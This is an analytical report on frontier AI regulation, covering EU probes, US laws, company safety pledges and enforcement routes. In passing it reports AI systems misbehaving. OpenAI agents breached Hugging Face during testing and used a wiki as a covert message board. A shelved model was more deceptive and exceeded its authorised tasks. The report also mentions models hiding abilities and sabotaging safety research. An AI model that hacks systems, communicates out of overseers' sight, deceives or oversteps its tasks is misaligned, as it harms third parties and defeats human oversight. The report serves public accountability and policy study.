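| November | European Commission | Further questions to both companies | Replies under assessment |

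The Commission has toughened its language faster than its formal actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It could open formal probes as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

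Even if the Act covers internal testing, which is disputed, OpenAI could object that a fine for the breaches would be retroactive, because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. The Commission could more easily penalise an incomplete answer or a late incident report after that date. OpenAI eventually reported that its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Regnier would not tell reporters when that report arrived, and Cornelißen cites reporting that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

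The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Each investigative step restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the EU to move faster. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they urged it to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their computing and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The second demand seems more useful, since a regulator that can't check an answer will struggle to prove that it was misleading.

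The lack of penalties so far is weak evidence of leniency. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, South Korea's grace period is still running, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months without an announced lawsuit, which is slightly stronger evidence, though the law's narrow triggers explain much of the absence.

Privacy regulators acted against AI developers much earlier. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which the company challenged in court. The case concerned personal data, including children's, rather than whether the model was dangerous.

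### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then issued the December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the department has to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. A conflict is hard to show while Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The department has joined xAI's case against Colorado, but as of early December 2026 no court had struck down any of the three frontier laws.

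If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would lose its only penalties written for frontier developers. Its power to stop a model wouldn't change, because the states never had that power.

Several members of Congress now want to go in the opposite direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

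- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Developers would therefore have less warning of what might lead to a block.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This reverses the usual position, in which a company can release a model unless someone stops it.
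- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which improves the bills' chances, but President Trump could still veto them. DLA Piper describes a milder bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers.

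### The case against stopping powers

The Fable 5 order gave opponents of letting officials shut down models their best example. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, and one narrow jailbreak justifies a shutdown, officials can find grounds to shut down any model.

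The order raised concerns about political abuse. Just Security finds no clear reason why the government singled out Anthropic, and notes that the Defense Department's earlier action against the company led some people to suspect targeting. Outsiders could not test that suspicion because the order was secret.

Stopping a model also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access within hours, and security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. If a rival's model has similar abilities, as Anthropic said was true here, attackers switch to it. A regulator that fears blame for approving a harmful model may refuse too many models, because the public rarely notices the benefits of a model it never received.

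These objections are strong against secret orders with no stated standard, but weaker against a power with published grounds, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, one-off private directives may be the only tool the Commerce Department has. A government that chooses not to legislate a power to stop models may still stop one in an emergency, with fewer protections for the company.

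The EU's procedure is much closer to what Anthropic asked for, though its interim measures would give a provider less chance to respond before losing market access. An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's is harder to defend at present because officials would have to judge every advanced model, including harmless ones, without an agreed measure of acceptable risk.

Another objection is that blocking a model's release comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing. A withdrawal order would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was never on the market. To prevent an incident like that, a government would need authority over how companies train and test their models. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to providing that authority.

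## Whether developers keep their promises and obey their duties

Frontier developers made safety promises years before any law required much of them, so there is more evidence about whether they keep their promises than about whether they obey their legal duties. Most of this evidence comes from researchers who compare a company's promises with what it has published. These comparisons can show that a company has disclosed nothing about a promise, but they rarely prove that the company broke it.

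### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an exact excerpt from the text. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

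The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did best on watermarking and tracing the origin of audio and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models and got full marks automatically. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure.

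A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with a zero may still have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, so the public had no other evidence of whether they kept their promises.

A high score is also weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

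### The Seoul commitments and the published frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the Seoul summit of May 2024, are more demanding. The twenty companies that eventually signed them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Publishing a framework is the easiest of these promises to check. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three from China, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

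The other 12 companies published frameworks that commit them to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall has causes other than immature science.

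These scores measure what companies promised, so a company that scored 34% may have kept every promise it made. More seriously, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Companies also revise their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions and recorded each material change, such as a weaker verb or a higher threshold. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions did not fully identify 64% of the material changes, including 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the improvements. Zhu used a language model for the first round of coding and reviewed about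 a third of the entries individually. No second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the findings.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the index, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

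Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several members of the grading panel are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. Both are reasons to treat the grades with caution. But anyone can check developers' retreat from commitments to pause by comparing their old and new frameworks, and Zhu found the same tendency with a different method.

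These companies loosened their promises to stop as their models approached the point where those promises might have applied. A company might have good reasons to revise a pledge it made in 2024, when nobody had much experience setting thresholds, but a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

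The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
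4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord acknowledges that governments might one day turn these measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

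The September text had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies are to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The December list names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

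The table puts the Accord through the five-question test for an operational obligation.

| Question | Text of 29 September | Added on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | Six named companies |
| What must they do? | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Adopt minimum internal standards for technical controls |
| When? | No dates | 31 December and 31 January, but no date for finishing an audit |
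| What evidence reaches outsiders? | An outside auditor sees the controls; the reports go to the board committee | A roadmap for technical controls |
| What follows if they fail? | Nothing | Nothing |

The Accord therefore fails the test, mainly on the last two questions. It improves on the 2023 commitments because an outside auditor is supposed to check whether the controls work, but the auditor reports to the company's own board. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring missed half of its agents' hacking attempts, the public and the government might never learn of it. Wang and colleagues had recommended that, within about six months of signing, companies publish a report on what they had done. A similar requirement would have fixed much of this problem.

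It is also unclear how good the audits will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the question is fair. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly consultancy and giving it almost nothing to examine.

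### Compliance with SB 53 and the EU rules

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's framework.

The dispute is about when the framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this classification required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was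 "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

By early December, California's Attorney General had announced no lawsuit over the complaint. Outsiders can't say who was right without knowing what OpenAI's staff understood the condition to mean before the release. But an unclear commitment helps the company that wrote it, because the state would have to prove that the stricter interpretation was correct, and SB 53 has no rule that ambiguous wording counts against the developer.

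OpenAI's clarification may have only explained what the framework already meant. But if it narrowed the commitment, OpenAI arguably should have revised the framework and published a justification, as SB 53 requires for material changes.

A company can follow this revision rule and still leave readers unsure what changed, because a justification explains only why a framework changed. Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of the changes. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy with each revision of its main safety policy, but changes to its separate framework for SB 53 are harder to follow. A changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company's website for such documents no longer has the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Requiring developers to keep old versions online and mark the changes would add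 almost no work for them.

The public knows even less about compliance with the EU's safety duties, because companies send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence. The AI Office is still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about incidents. The clearest public evidence of non-compliance is the missing training-data summaries, since outsiders can check whether these have been published.

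There is some evidence that the laws prompt developers to write frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which are less exposed to those laws, still had not published one. Nor had Mistral, although it signed the EU's Code, which requires developers to give the AI Office a framework but not always to publish it. The institute's reviewers still thought the new frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

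California officials may be able to say more about whether developers comply once they have worked with the law longer. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### A shelved model and a request for regulation

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

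Holding back a nearly finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is better evidence of restraint than a signed pledge. OpenAI also made this decision itself, whereas the US government requested the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in the summer, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). But OpenAI could have held the model back for several reasons.

OpenAI had some legal reason to wait. SB 53 requires it to follow its own framework, and by signing the EU's Code it promised not to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The AI Office was also asking developers about their safety practices at the time. But OpenAI cited company standards, and a model can do badly in alignment tests without crossing any threshold for catastrophic risk. No public evidence suggests that a release would have been illegal.

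Reputation probably mattered more. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and the news about Astra came out the day before the White House signing. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Another incident would have seriously damaged the company's reputation.

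OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the decision. It was launching AI agents that act on customers' behalf, and few businesses want an agent that lies or exceeds its instructions. Because a safer model was also a better product, the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and commercial interest conflicted.

Some further facts would help to separate these explanations:

- **When OpenAI set the standard.** A pass mark fixed before the tests would suggest that the company was following a rule. One chosen afterwards would suggest a judgment about that week's risks.
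- **How GPT-6.2 did on the same tests.** If it passed at the original mark, the standard held. If OpenAI lowered the mark, the delay achieved much less.
- **Whether staff kept using GPT-6.1.** Continued internal use would suggest that OpenAI was more worried about customers and publicity than about losing control of the model.
- **Where the delay applied.** A model held back only in Europe would point to European law. OpenAI shelved this one altogether, so that law is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

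Most of this information is inside the company, though the AI Office could request some of it.

In August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

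Both proposals address what had gone wrong at OpenAI the month before, so the company may simply have learned from the experience. It had also paused some internal work on a forthcoming model called Astra until it could strengthen its security. But OpenAI said these safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would put the same burden on its rivals. Darren Kimura, an AI executive quoted in the article, said competitors might not have the systems and resources to absorb such costs.

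How much this would protect OpenAI from competition depends on which companies the new duties covered. If they covered only large frontier developers, as SB 53's heavier duties do, they would apply to Google and Anthropic, which can afford to comply, and start-ups would be exempt. If they covered every company that trains a frontier model, Kimura's concern would be much better founded.

A company gives up almost nothing by posting on LinkedIn, so the request is weaker evidence of commitment than the shelved model. A better test will be what OpenAI does when legislators draft a bill. California's committee analyses list a bill's supporters and opponents, so outsiders can see whether the company backs the detailed text, including any parts it doesn't already comply with.

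### How a promise becomes enforceable later

A voluntary promise can gain legal force under existing law if a company uses it to win customers, investors or government contracts. The law then treats the promise as a statement that other people relied on.

**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. A claim is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission used the Act to enforce Facebook's privacy promises. It accused the company of breaking them and settled the case with an order in 2012. It later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

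State attorneys general are trying this approach against OpenAI, and a group of them wrote to the company in August 2026 about the Hugging Face breach. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), accuses OpenAI of failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

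Florida's Attorney General has gone further and sued under the state's deceptive-practices law, asking the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Eight more states sued in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

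This route works best for specific factual claims made to customers. If a signatory of the Accord announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, a prosecutor would have a straightforward case. A promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to enforce, because courts often treat such language as ordinary boasting. It would also be harder to show that customers chose a chatbot because of how its developer isolates test environments.

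Under securities law, a company that sells shares to the public can be liable if it misleads investors about something important. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a prospectus described safety tests that the company had not carried out, investors who lost money could sue.

However, securities law encourages companies to disclose dangers more than to reduce them, because a clear warning helps protect a company from lawsuits even if it does nothing about the danger. But American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. A developer whose models have broken into other organisations' systems would therefore risk a lawsuit if it told investors only that this "could" happen.

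Private companies face less of this pressure because they publish no prospectus, although they can't lawfully deceive investors either. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may help the company resist investors' demands for faster releases, but it postpones the disclosures that a listing would require.

A government agency can write a safety promise into a contract and end the contract if the supplier breaks it. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid can also owe the federal government three times what the government lost. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The Justice Department has already used this law against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

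The White House could therefore give the Accord legal force for companies that sell to the government, without waiting for Congress. Agencies could require each supplier to certify that an independent auditor had tested its controls, and a false certification could be very costly. The administration has already used procurement rules to demand political neutrality from language models. But a government can also use its buying power to weaken a developer's safeguards, as in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, where the company wanted to keep limits on military uses of Claude.
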